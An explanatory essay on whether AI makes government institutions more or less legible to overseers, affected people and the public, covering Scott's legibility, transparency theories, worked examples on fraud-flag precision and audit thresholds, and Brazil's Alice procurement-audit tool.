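# Does AI make institutions more or less legible to the people they govern?

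## What legibility means and who is reading whom

Legibility, in the study of government, means how far someone can see, understand and check what another party does. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects it in two main ways. Auditors and investigators use AI as an audit tool to search payment records, contracts and tax returns for fraud, error or unusual spending, and a person then examines the results. Benefit offices, tax authorities and grant-makers also use AI as a decision layer between a person's case and its outcome, where it scores, sorts, recommends or refuses.

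AI has no single effect on how legible institutions are to the people they govern, because legibility depends on what is being read and who is reading it. The same system can make a ministry more legible to one person and less legible to another. An auditor who can compare every payment the ministry made last year sees more of it than earlier auditors, who had to work from samples. A claimant whose payment stops after that comparison may see less than an earlier claimant, who could at least ask the clerk.

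### Scott's sense of the word

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of why large state schemes fail by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, popularized the term "legibility". Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind". Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, land, harvests or even identities, so they sometimes taxed and conscripted so heavily that people fled or revolted, and sometimes left resources untouched. Over several centuries, states made society easier to read by imposing permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land registers, censuses and a single official language.

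Scott's later summary of the argument, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), gives an example from Connecticut. People in the town of Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and people in several other towns use the same name for their own roads to Durham. These names work well for locals but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, which is why the state's maps show Route 77.

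Scott describes how officials get facts they can use. Someone sets a common unit or category, someone else sorts each case into it, and the office adds up the results into totals that nobody had before. A tree is recorded as a size class, and a complicated working life as "gainfully employed" or not. Officials no longer see whatever the categories leave out. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony counted timber and ignored fodder, fruit, bark and resin. Then they replanted the forests in single-species rows that were easier to count. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted and the trees declined. A mistake in an official file can also outweigh an unrecorded truth for years.

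Scott argued that legibility increases what a state can do, for good or ill. Health officials in Atlanta discovered Legionnaires' disease because a network of hospitals reported to them in a standard form. In 1941 the city statistics office in occupied Amsterdam mapped where Jewish residents lived, and the occupiers used the map to round them up. For Scott, catastrophe also required overconfident planners, a coercive government and a society too weak to resist.

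### Turning the question round

In all of this, officials are reading citizens. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, sums up the concept as "the view from the systematizer to the person". Scott discusses the reverse, how well people can read the state, only in passing. He compares the authorities to highway patrolmen in mirrored sunglasses. He also describes how the French state began to require French for petitions, court cases and school papers. This made the provinces easier for Paris to read, but many people who spoke other languages found their own government harder to read and came to need lawyers, notaries and clerks as guides to it.

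In *Learning Like a State*, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeff Gordon propose "seeing like a citizen", a way of governing that starts from problems as the people affected experience them, including problems that the state's own data systems cause. This is a proposal for reform and does not explain how to measure what citizens can see now. The accounting scholar David Heald is more useful for that, since *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (2022) distinguishes transparency by the direction of view. Upwards transparency lets those in authority watch those beneath them, including citizens, while downwards transparency lets the governed watch their governors. Outsiders may also see into an organisation, and insiders may see out. Any of these can exist without the others.

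Heald also distinguishes nominal transparency, where an institution complies with disclosure rules, from effective transparency, where an audience can access, understand and use the information. An institution can have the first without the second, and Heald's example is British public accounts. The United Kingdom scores highly on international indexes of fiscal openness, but for more than 25 years its Treasury denied that it used public-private partnerships to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this was the key motivation for using them. An executive may also comply with a transparency law in order to defeat it, by publishing far more than anyone can read.

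Official categories also shape how agencies record what citizens tell them. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents on three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's ordinance on community control of police surveillance. They argue that agencies record public input as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which have no place for demands not to deploy a system at all, so those demands go unrecorded. Oakland was a partial exception. Because the study is a close reading of official language in three cases picked for their differences, it can show how objections are left out of the record but not how often this happens.

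### The state reading its own offices

Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, define legibility as what the state can reliably observe and act upon. They add that the state is really legislators, courts, agencies and investigators with competing aims. Much of the reading in government is therefore one office trying to work out what another is doing.

Institutions often find it harder to read their own records than outsiders expect. The inspector general of the US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) could not give an opinion on the department's accounts for fiscal year 2025, because the department could not supply enough reliable evidence. DoW OIG (2026) lists 26 material weaknesses, meaning failings serious enough that errors could pass undetected. Still, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, credits the department's financial audits with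 cost savings and better "visibility over assets and inventory", and the Marine Corps has earned a clean opinion every year since fiscal 2023.

Making an institution legible does not guarantee that anyone will act on the information. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared government records of the same schools across databases and over time to find out which schools the state could track consistently. Based on a preliminary analysis, Phillips says "not much" happens once a school or clinic becomes legible.

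San Francisco has used AI to read its own law. According to the City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, the city's codes and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. A tool from Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, found every report the code requires departments to write. The City Attorney's staff asked departments which reports were obsolete, duplicative or unnecessary, and proposed to delete or consolidate 174. In July 2026 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed the 362-page ordinance by 7 votes to 4. Mission Local (2026) reports objections that the ordinance was too large for a single vote, and concern about changes to reporting on surveillance. Stanford HAI describes the use of the same approach on 500 million words of state statutes. It also describes an executive order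 by New York's governor that draws on the work.

The city's lawyers can read the code better than before. But mandatory reports also help make departments legible to legislators and residents, and the departments that advised on which reports to drop were the ones that had to write them. How much residents lost depends on whether anyone was reading the reports, which a search of the code cannot show.

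### Who reads, and what

Three kinds of reader matter most. Overseers are the auditors, inspectors general, legislatures, courts and senior managers who supervise an institution. Affected people are the claimants, taxpayers, bidders and grant holders whose cases are at stake. The general public includes the journalists and researchers who read on its behalf. Each kind of reader may want to see patterns of spending, the rules that officials or machines apply, or the reasons for a decision in one case, which gives nine combinations of reader and what they want to see.

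| Reader | Spending patterns | Rules applied | Reasons in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Which offices, suppliers or types of claim stand out across all payments | The law, the software that implements it, and whether the two match | The complete file of any case chosen for review |
| Affected person | How people in similar circumstances fared | The tests a claim has to meet | Why this claim came out as it did, in enough detail to dispute |
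| General public | Where money goes and how much goes astray | What a system does, to whom, and how often it errs | Usually little, apart from cases that reach a court or the press |

Evidence about one cell of the table is weak evidence about the others. A tool that finds duplicate invoices improves legibility in the top left cell but does not, by itself, help a person whose claim an office refused. Legibility is deliberately limited in some cells. Institutions keep other people's files closed to protect privacy, and agencies often argue that publishing the rules would help people cheat. Heald's distinction also applies in every cell, because a rule that the affected person could obtain but not understand is only nominally legible.

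People also move between rows. A claimant who appeals brings in a court, which is an overseer, to examine a single set of reasons. An official who must approve a machine's recommendation supervises the machine, but may know no more about the reasons for the recommendation than the claimant does.

### Three kinds of system

Legibility also depends on the type of system. Fixed rules run by computer are the simplest. A programmer writes each step in advance, such as sending a letter if the income a claimant declared differs from the employer's figure by more than a set amount. Anyone who has the rule can work through a case by hand and reach the same result. But a bad rule is wrong for thousands of people at once, and its simplicity doesn't help a claimant who never sees it. Some of the best-known scandals in automated government, including Australia's Robodebt, involved fixed rules and not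 AI in the current sense.

The qualification is needed because the meaning of "AI" has changed. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AI researchers from the 1950s to the 1980s worked largely with rules that people had written. The term now usually refers to neural networks, whose internal numbers are set automatically from data.

Other systems use models that learn to score cases. In the most common version, officials supply past cases with their outcomes, such as claims that investigators marked fraudulent or honest. The model predicts the outcome of each case, and a training procedure repeatedly compares these predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The trained model then gives each new case a risk score, a number used to rank cases by how likely they are to involve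 fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the case for checking, delay or refusal. The training data contain only what investigators found, so fraud that nobody investigated counts as honest.

Other scoring models are trained without recorded answers. They pick out records that differ from most others, such as a supplier whose invoices all fall just below the amount that requires a second signature. That supplier may be splitting invoices to avoid the requirement, or may simply sell something at that price.

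Some scoring models are short enough to print on a page, but large neural networks are not, and Törnberg and colleagues stress that developers build these networks to predict rather than to explain. Fourcade and Gordon point out that the categories in Scott's argument came from officials, who decided in advance what to count, whereas categories can now emerge from patterns in the data. A citizen could dispute a named category such as "gainfully employed", but a learned model may put people in groups that have no name. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests how much this matters in a working benefit office.

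Large language models, the newest kind, learn from very large amounts of text. They can read documents and follow instructions in ordinary words, such as an instruction to list every contract that a department awarded without competition. According to Apolitical, San Francisco used such models to search its municipal code. A citizen who obtained the instruction would understand it, but how the model gets from the instruction to a verdict on one file is much harder to trace, and the written reason it gives may not be what produced the verdict.

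An institution can use any of these systems as an audit tool or to make decisions. It might use the same risk score to refer a claim to an investigator or to stop the payment until the claimant proves innocence.

### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones. It therefore catches 800 frauds, misses 200, and wrongly flags 3,960 honest claims, which are called false positives.

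Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent or wrong:

precision = 800 / (800 + 3,960) = 800 / 4,760 ≈ 17%

About five in every six people the model flags have done nothing wrong, even though it wrongly flags only 4% of honest claims. The 4% figure does not mean that 96% of flags are correct, because honest claimants so outnumber dishonest ones that a small share of them is more people than a large share of the frauds. If 10% of claims were fraudulent instead of 1%, 69% of the model's flags would be correct, so the precision measured in a high-fraud pilot can be badly misleading when the agency extends the model to everyone. At 1%, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.81% of honest claims for most of its flags to be correct.

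An auditor who checks the 4,760 flagged claims finds 800 frauds, compared with about 48 from checking the same number at random. The auditor may also see patterns in the flagged claims that were invisible among all the claims, such as a shared bank account or a run of identical addresses.

An honest claimant has a 1 in 25 chance of being on that list. If the agency uses human review, in which an official checks the model's output before it takes effect, and the official clears the claim the same afternoon, the claimant may never notice. If the flag stops payment, 3,960 honest people go without money until they can show that they are honest. Each may get a letter asking for more documents and have no way to tell whether a rule, a score or a random check prompted it. Being told the score, say 0.83, would help little, because a claimant can only rebut specific reasons, such as a mismatch between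 the rent on the form and the landlord's tax return.

A newspaper reader sees whatever the agency announces. It could truthfully report 800 frauds found, a detection rate of 80%, or an accuracy of 95.8%, counting every claim that the model sorted correctly. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. To work out the precision, the reader needs to know how many claims the model flagged and how many of those checks showed to be fraudulent. An agency that publishes only its successes leaves out the 3,960 honest claims that the model flagged.

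The 200 missed frauds are hard to find because they are among the 95,240 claims the model did not flag. An auditor who checked a random thousand of those claims would expect to find about two. The example assumes that the model catches 80% of frauds, but a real agency would have to check many thousands of unflagged claims to learn that rate.

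## Theoretical arguments for each answer

In that example, the flags helped the auditor but could leave thousands of honest claimants defending themselves without knowing why. Scholars disagree about whether better rules could prevent that outcome or whether it is inherent in the technology. Some expect AI to make institutions more legible, because it reduces the work of reading long records and because anyone with access to a model can run experiments on it that nobody can run on an official. Others reply that most people lack that access and could do little with it if they had it.

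### Making government cheaper to read

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from what Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads, new technology has forced the American government to hire specialists, and the judges and legislators who supervise them have struggled to follow their work. Courts responded by checking whether agencies had followed procedure by keeping a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Agencies then wrote longer records to pass this check. One recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air changed a single number, but it took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and its 200-page explanation is an example of what Heald calls nominal transparency.

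Such records lack what Caputo calls "scrutability", which is how well outsiders can understand what an agency decided, on what grounds, and who was responsible. It is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility. AI could make scrutability easier to achieve. A congressional aide could ask in ordinary words which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate and how the result changes under different ones. Instead of today's form letter citing a regulation, a claimant could get a letter explaining that the medical evidence did not rule out desk work and naming the evidence that would. Caputo thinks AI can help most with mass decisions on benefits and permits, where the criteria exist in advance, and least with choices between competing values.

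Caputo accepts that an agency running the chatbot that explains it could tune the chatbot to flatter the agency's proposals, and suggests that an independent body check samples of the answers. Because a language model's written reason may not be what produced its verdict, Caputo would also check every citation against the file and test whether the system treats similar cases the way the stated reason implies.

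### Experiments on a model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) defends that last check more fully. The paper is about how to prove discrimination in hiring, admissions and bail. An official accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know the real reason for a decision, since psychologists have found that people often construct their reasons afterwards. Reading a program's code doesn't settle the matter either, because in general the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it. But an outsider with access can run it as often as necessary.

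Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "trainer", the procedure that learns from past cases, from the "screener", the formula it produces to score new ones. If a system scores benefit claims for fraud, an investigator would ask which past cases the trainer used, which facts about claimants it had, and what outcome its designers chose for it to predict. A model trained to predict "an investigator found fraud" may largely reproduce earlier investigators' choices about whom to investigate. To test the screener, the investigator can enter the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality. If the risk score jumps from 0.31 to 0.83, nationality affects the score. If the score doesn't change, the investigator can vary the postcode, which can stand in for nationality. An investigator can't run the same test on a caseworker, because a person can't decide a claim again under identical conditions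 with only one fact changed.

Enough of these experiments would let a court find the cause of a gap in outcomes between two groups. The formula may use a forbidden trait, the designers may have chosen a target or data that disadvantage one group, or the groups may differ for reasons outside the system. Building a model also requires someone to put trade-offs into numbers. Caseworkers always flagged some honest people, but nobody had to write down how many were acceptable for each fraud caught.

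This depends on the agency storing the model and its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that, without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect. Even with them, only people with access to the records can examine the model, and these are usually auditors, courts or litigants with good lawyers. The experiments also show only how the score responds to the facts in a file, not whether those facts are right.

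### A dossier for each system

Caputo would require agencies to keep such records. Whenever an agency relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases, it would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, the file that American courts review. The dossier would describe what the system does, whether an official reviews its output and how often that official disagrees. It would also include the source of the data, error rates for different groups, results of attempts to break the system, known faults in its explanations, and the name of the person in charge. A vendor could still claim trade secrets, but the agency would have to say what was missing and why.

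Two further rules would give the dossier legal force. Retraining a model can change who gets a benefit without anyone amending a regulation, so an agency would have to give notice of any update that shifted approval rates, the factors behind decisions or the treatment of particular groups. If an update in effect changed the rule, the agency would have to follow the ordinary process for amending rules. Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested its system and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed.

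The claimant would then be trusting a court, which trusts auditors, who trust tests. Caputo anticipates the objection that this only adds procedure, and says the proposal fails unless oversight becomes cheaper relative to what it oversees. If the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models, the dossier is just more paperwork. Caputo also hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's reasoning from its internal activity, which would let courts review substance again, but presents this as speculative.

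### Several kinds of opacity

Whether a dossier helps people understand a system depends on why the system was hard to understand. Jenna Burrell's influential paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three obstacles. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose. Outsiders may lack the skill to read code. And a model may work in a way that matches no human reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot explain it. Burrell's example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits, whose internal units do not correspond to the features people might expect, such as loops and strokes.

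Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Publishing the weights of a large network ends the secrecy, but doesn't help a claimant understand the network. Hiring a programmer makes up for the claimant's lack of technical skill, but not for a model too complex to summarize. The experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues describe work around that complexity, provided that the agency gives someone access to the model.

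Engstrom (2024) argues in *The Automated State* that the law deliberately permits much of the opacity around automated government. American courts have long declined to review agencies' decisions about whom to pursue, to avoid second-guessing their priorities. An agency that uses a model to choose targets is therefore automating decisions that were already hard to see. Appeals can correct individual errors in benefit decisions but do little to change the system that produced them.

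Using vendors' software also makes it harder for the public to see how an agency's AI works. The Knight Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that the US Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency controls, but a company that licenses software to an agency often keeps control of the code. Even when the agency has the code, the vendor can argue that it is a trade secret. One study the essay cites counted 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, nearly half of them supplied by vendors or built with private firms. Requests sometimes succeed, as when litigants obtained a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency used in setting greenhouse gas policy.

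The essay also objects to accountability that consists of verifying that the rules were followed. An institution could pass such a check while keeping most of its workings secret, and the public would have no part in the check. The same objection applies to deference to audit, though less strongly, because the dossier is subject to the same disclosure rules as the rest of the administrative record.

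### "The computer decided"

Fourcade and Gordon focus more on how a model affects the people who work with it than on what it hides. In older bureaucracies, a citizen could question an official's reasoning after a decision. As software takes over the judgment, officials lose discretion and confidence in their own reading of a case. They can then say, perhaps truthfully, that the computer decided and that they can't explain why.

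Their example is a budget tool that cut the benefits of disabled people in Idaho under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. It took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to discover that the cause was gross errors in a simple spreadsheet. The tool used no machine learning, so the case is weak evidence about that technology. It is better evidence that a belief in "the algorithm" can shield an agency from questions. In Burrell's terms, the obstacles were secrecy and a lack of technical skill, and a competent accountant with the file could have overcome both.

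Fourcade and Gordon also doubt that open data makes up the difference, since an agency can publish a great deal of uncontroversial data, such as bus timetables. They suggest, without testing it, that the state may become more opaque as citizens become less so, because the more data people hand over, the more the state can use complex models. But they also describe earlier civil servants as sometimes corrupt and often prejudiced.

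### Who gains from an explanation

The usual answer to these worries is a duty to explain. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks who gains power when an agency explains itself, and criticizes two popular methods.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, for example that an applicant for a residence permit would have succeeded with more money in the bank. It is easy to follow, and the agency can produce it without explaining how the model works. But the applicant still cannot tell whether the rule is sensible, or why the agency suggested this change when others might also have worked. Pamuk imagines parents learning from a child-protection tool that they must move house or start mental health treatment to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, so the explanation that helps them reach their goal would also give the state power over how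 they live.

Human officials give people similar instructions. Pamuk replies that a parent can argue with an official, that an algorithm's advice is less likely to make sense, and that people who follow the advice make the model's predictions look better, which makes the model harder to reform. The objection is strongest when the advice intrudes on someone's life, and much weaker when the advice is to send a missing payslip. Counterfactuals can also leave errors hidden. A claimant who is told that they would have qualified with an income $200 lower still doesn't know which income figure the agency used.

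The other method is to disclose as much as possible about the model. Specialists often do this by building a simpler model that imitates the complex one and reporting which inputs counted most. The imitation may be poor, its builders decide what to emphasize, and most people can't understand the results unless someone explains them. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so the explaining is left to outside experts, often from the firm that built the system. Pamuk therefore sees citizens becoming dependent on the state under the first method and on experts under the second, but concedes that transparency may well help them contest decisions if the alternative is total opacity.

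Pamuk's own proposal is a "system-level justification", in which officials defend in ordinary language what a system is for, what it maximizes and who bears the burdens. One test case is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Knowing which phrases the tool weighed most heavily would not tell the public whether a visa ought to depend on them. Pamuk's proposal is mainly for the public, since even a good justification would not tell a particular student which post led to their visa being revoked.

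### The gaming argument

Agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that people who know how a system picks cases will learn to avoid being picked. The UK tax authority has used this argument to resist disclosure, and the US tax authority keeps its audit criteria secret.

Suppose a tax authority audits every claim above $10,000 for a certain deduction. Of the people who claim it, 20,000 honestly claim $4,000 and 500 honestly claim $14,000. Another 1,000 spent $4,000 but would like to claim $14,000. Audits always find the true amount, and anyone caught overclaiming pays the missing tax plus an equal fine.

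While the $10,000 audit threshold is secret, the dishonest filers claim $14,000. The tax authority audits 1,500 people and catches all 1,000 dishonest filers, so 67% of its audits find cheating. After it publishes the threshold, every dishonest filer claims $9,900. The authority then audits only the 500 honest people above the threshold and misses $5.9 million of false deductions. A chart of the claims would show a spike just below $10,000.

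For a sharp threshold, then, the argument is sound. Random audits change it, though less than one might hope. Suppose the authority publishes the threshold and also audits a random 5% of the claims below it. Someone who hides *x* dollars keeps the benefit if no audit comes and loses the same amount to the fine if one does. (The amounts here are false deductions, and the tax at stake is a fixed share of them.) With an audit probability of *p*:

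expected gain = (1 − *p*)*x* − *px* = (1 − 2*p*)*x*

At a 5% audit rate, a cheat who claims $9,900 can expect to gain 90% of $5,900, or $5,310. Cheating stops paying only when the audit rate reaches 50%. People may fear an audit more than this calculation implies, but the authority can't rely on that.

It could instead publish a sliding scale, with the chance of an audit rising steadily from 20% for a $4,000 claim to 70% for a $14,000 one. Claimants would then have no threshold to stay just below. The most profitable false claim would be $7,000, with a 35% chance of an audit and an expected gain of only $900.

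| Policy | Audits | Honest filers audited | Cheats caught | False deductions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | None |
| Published threshold | 500 | 500 | 0 | $5.9 million |
| Published threshold plus 5% random audits | 1,550 | 1,500 | 50 | $5.6 million |
| Published sliding scale | 4,700 | 4,350 | 350 | $1.95 million |

The authority can therefore publish its entire rule and still make cheating barely worthwhile, but it needs about three times as many audits as with a secret threshold, and most of them fall on honest people. Secrecy saves staff, but some people learn the threshold sooner than others. Someone who files one return a year learns almost nothing about it, while a tax adviser with several hundred clients can see which of them the authority audits and work out roughly where the line is. Eventually the people who can pay for advice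 know the rule, but honest filers and researchers still don't.

Random audits are more useful for measurement than for deterrence. In the example, 1,050 of them find about 50 cheats, which implies about 1,000 in all, or between 700 and 1,300 allowing for sampling error. Knowing how random audits work doesn't help anyone avoid one, so the agency can publish the method and the result, and tell the people it picks exactly why it picked them.

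### What an agency could still publish

People can game a rule only if they know it and can change what it measures without changing the facts. An authority can therefore publish a lot about a system without helping people game it. Knowing the system's purpose doesn't help a cheat decide how much to claim, and neither does knowing that a third of the people the authority audited were honest. Publishing the data sources is mostly safe too, and a warning that the authority compares tax returns with employers' records may deter more fraud than it enables. One exception is an Italian tool, mentioned by Fourcade and Gordon, that compares people's recorded spending with their declared income. Anyone who knows about that comparison has a reason to keep spending out of the records.

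Giving individuals reasons after an audit needs more care, because the outcome and the decision to audit require separate explanations. "We disallowed $10,000 because your receipts covered only $4,000" applies a public rule on deductions, but "We audited you because your claim was above $10,000" reveals the audit threshold. Pamuk notes that counterfactual explanations avoid the usual objections to opening up a model, including gaming. In this example, they avoid the gaming objection only when they explain the outcome. Telling people how much less they would have had to claim to avoid an audit reveals the threshold as surely as publishing the code.

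The argument also depends on selection leading only to a check. If a flag stops a payment, the selection rule becomes part of the test for getting paid, and an agency that hides the rule withholds the reason for its decision. Nor does the argument justify hiding information from an overseer who can keep it secret. Caputo suggests that courts let a challenger's experts examine a vendor's system under a protective order, and the same kind of order would work for an audit threshold.

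When an agency cannot explain each output, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) recommends substitutes: stable published principles on what the system is meant to do and will not do, short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. An agency could provide all of these and still keep secret its threshold for checking someone. It could also publish Pamuk's system-level justification, since a statement of aims would not help anyone fake a receipt. The gaming argument therefore justifies withholding only a narrow set of facts about how an agency chooses whom to check.

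### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions for overseers, affected people and the general public.

| Theory | Overseers | Affected people | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo | See more at falling cost, if agencies keep dossiers | Get specific reasons in place of form letters | Can question long records with AI tools |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Can prove or rule out discrimination by experiment, if agencies store the model and data | Benefit mainly through lawsuits | Learn what others' tests reveal |
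| Burrell | Need access and expertise, and still cannot restate what a large model does | Gain little from disclosure alone | Gain little from disclosure alone |
| Fourcade and Gordon | Question officials who cannot explain their own decisions | Meet decisions that nobody answers for | Get plenty of data on minor matters |
| Pamuk | Rely on outside experts, often vendors | Learn what to change but not whether the decision was right | Get technical detail they cannot judge |
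| Gaming argument | Can safely see everything | Can get reasons for an outcome but not for selection | Can see aims and error rates but not thresholds |

Some of these predictions are compatible. Caputo could be right about what a well-run agency might do while Fourcade and Gordon are right about what most agencies will do. Evidence can distinguish between the accounts on other points. If Caputo is right, checking a system should take fewer resources as agencies gain experience, and letters to claimants should become more specific. If Fourcade and Gordon are right, officials should find it harder to account for decisions, even at agencies that publish more. Pamuk's account implies that people who receive explanations will follow them without getting better at spotting wrong decisions. If the gaming argument is right, behaviour will shift after an agency discloses a rule, which can be measured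 wherever an agency has disclosed one.

Theoretical arguments cannot show how often AI makes institutions more or less legible. Engstrom expects a success story for every horror story about automated government, and urges researchers to study how agencies build and use their tools instead of retelling the worst cases. Researchers also need evidence to determine whether agencies keep the records that Kleinberg and colleagues require, and whether the reasons in a letter match the factors that changed the score. All these writers accept that human officials were hard to understand, but none of them measures how well claimants understood refusals written by clerks. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether a poor machine-written letter is worse than the one it replaced.

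## What agencies report from AI audits of public spending

Most of the evidence that AI can expose how governments spend money comes from agencies describing their own tools. Brazil has the longest record. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, built Alice (short for "analyser of bids, contracts and notices" in Portuguese), a program that looks for problems in a purchase before the government pays. Brazilian auditors had usually examined contracts during the work or after it ended, when recovering money could require a slow and expensive court case.

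### How Alice checks a tender

A tender notice states what a public office wants to buy and what bidders must prove to compete. An official who wants a particular firm to win can add requirements that few others meet. In 2014 CGU's office in the state of Mato Grosso listed 21 ways in which notices commonly restricted competition. Three CGU auditors, Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, write in *Alice* (2022) that the tool began as a way to find such restrictions without an auditor reading the whole notice. The federal purchasing site blocked automatic downloads with a captcha, so one of the auditors paid for a service whose workers solved the puzzles by hand for about 50 US cents per thousand.

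Each day the program downloads new purchases from the federal purchasing portal, a state-owned bank's bidding site and the official gazette. It tests them all and emails the results to CGU and to the purchasing office's internal auditors. If a purchase meets preset criteria of value and risk, the program also opens an audit. The auditor has eight calendar days from the notice's publication to confirm or dismiss the alert, which leaves the buyer time to correct or withdraw the notice before bidding opens.

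Borges, Belga and colleagues describe 37 tests in *ALICE*. Some search the text for suspect wording, such as specifications so detailed that they favour one supplier. Others check the purchase against government databases, including lists of companies barred from public contracts. A price test estimates a normal price range from past government purchases, allowing for quantity and location. The other tests are mostly fixed rules, though machine learning helps to sort purchases into categories such as medicines and information technology. Alice's record is therefore mostly evidence about simple techniques used on a very large scale. An auditor can usually explain an alert by pointing to the clause or database entry that triggered it.

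Some of the problems these audits flag are easy to understand. Jornal Panorama Minas, a Brazilian newspaper, describes an alert about a federal body that planned to buy and serve half-litre bottles of mineral water at a reference price of R$147.65 each, or nearly US$28. Another alert led auditors to examine the budget for a road project, and officials then cut the reference price by about R$100 million.

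### What the billions count

CGU's best-known figure for Alice is R$9.7 billion, about US$1.8 billion at 2025 exchange rates. Rocha and colleagues define it as the value of tenders with signs of fraud or error that buyers suspended or cancelled between 2019 and June 2022. It does not measure savings. If a ministry suspends a R$100 million tender, corrects one clause and reissues it for R$98 million, the total rises by R$100 million but the public saves at most R$2 million.

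CGU's estimate of the benefit itself is much smaller, at R$1.3 billion for 2019 to 2022. The figure appears in *Robot Alice*, an entry in an online catalogue of innovations run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). CGU's staff supplied the text, so the entry does not independently confirm the figure. CGU generally counts a benefit when a buyer lowers an estimated cost or quantity, or cancels a suspect or unnecessary purchase, so it measures the benefit against what the buyer first planned to spend. But competition between bidders might have lowered the price anyway, and a buyer who cancels a purchase may make it later in another form.

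The 2025 figures are harder to interpret because CGU's annual report, *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), is inconsistent. The minister's foreword credits Alice with contributing to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion, but a later chapter puts the benefits at R$2.98 million, so one of these must be a slip. The same chapter gives the number of purchases analysed as 193,435. It then lists 88,101 from bodies that CGU audits and 196,178 from others, which add up to 284,279.

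Even if the larger sum is right, little of it was money saved in 2025. CGU puts the benefits of all its audit work that year at R$40.61 billion, mostly from disputed tax credits. Only R$525 million of that total had an immediate effect.

| Period | Purchases analysed | Follow-up | Headline value | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 139,566 | 646 recorded analyses | R$2.7 billion | Tenders suspended or cancelled |
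| 2023 | 190,923 | 203 audits | R$27 billion | All purchases that auditors examined |
| 2025 | 193,435 or 284,279 | 317 audits | Over R$35 billion | All purchases that auditors examined |

CGU's headline value grew about thirteenfold between 2021 and 2025, mainly because the agency changed what it counted. The 2023 and 2025 figures include the full price of purchases that auditors examined and found to be in order.

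CGU also contrasts the eight days allowed for an Alice audit with the 400 days that a conventional audit takes on average. OECD's *Public procurement*, an overview of AI in government purchasing, describes the difference as a cut in average audit times, but the two kinds of audit do different work. In an Alice audit, an auditor checks the alerts on one notice, while a conventional audit may examine how a national programme works in many towns. In 2025 CGU took an average of 281 days to deliver its audit reports.

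### More alerts than auditors

Reading tenders now takes little staff time. CGU's staff fell from 2,884 in January 2012 to 2,060 in December 2020, yet Alice now checks about 500 tenders a day. This gives some support to Caputo's hope that oversight will cost less relative to what it oversees, at least for finding suspicious purchases.

Acting on the findings still takes considerable resources. In 2021 the program raised alerts on 4,528 purchases by bodies that CGU audits, and CGU recorded an auditor's analysis for 646 of them, or 14%. Rocha and colleagues note that auditors may have settled others informally with the buyers. In 2025 there were alerts on 8,790 such purchases and 317 audits, or roughly one audit for every 28 purchases.

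Alice's early history shows that a working tool achieves little on its own. When CGU first tested it, some auditors objected that it might steer them towards the wrong tenders and undermine their judgment, and others worried that mandatory audits left no time for it. Management made it optional. In 2018 CGU found that the technology was adequate but staff had stopped using it because no procedure required anyone to deal with its alerts. Phillips's remark that "not much" happens once a school becomes legible also applied to Alice at that point. The results from 2019 onward came after CGU redesigned the procedure for handling alerts, added new tests and connected the program to its audit system.

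### Counting the false alerts

CGU's published totals don't include how often Alice is wrong. The developers measured this at the start. They tried 13 kinds of test on 140,888 past tenders, estimated each test's success rate from a sample, and set aside the worst performers. CGU still switches off tests that do badly, but neither Rocha and colleagues nor Borges and colleagues give the success rates.

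Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026) shows that the Defence Ministry received 127 Alice reports on its purchases in 2025, of which 29 contained alerts. The ministry's internal auditors judged one alert well founded and 28 unfounded. Precision was therefore about 3%, far below the 17% in the invented example of benefit claims.

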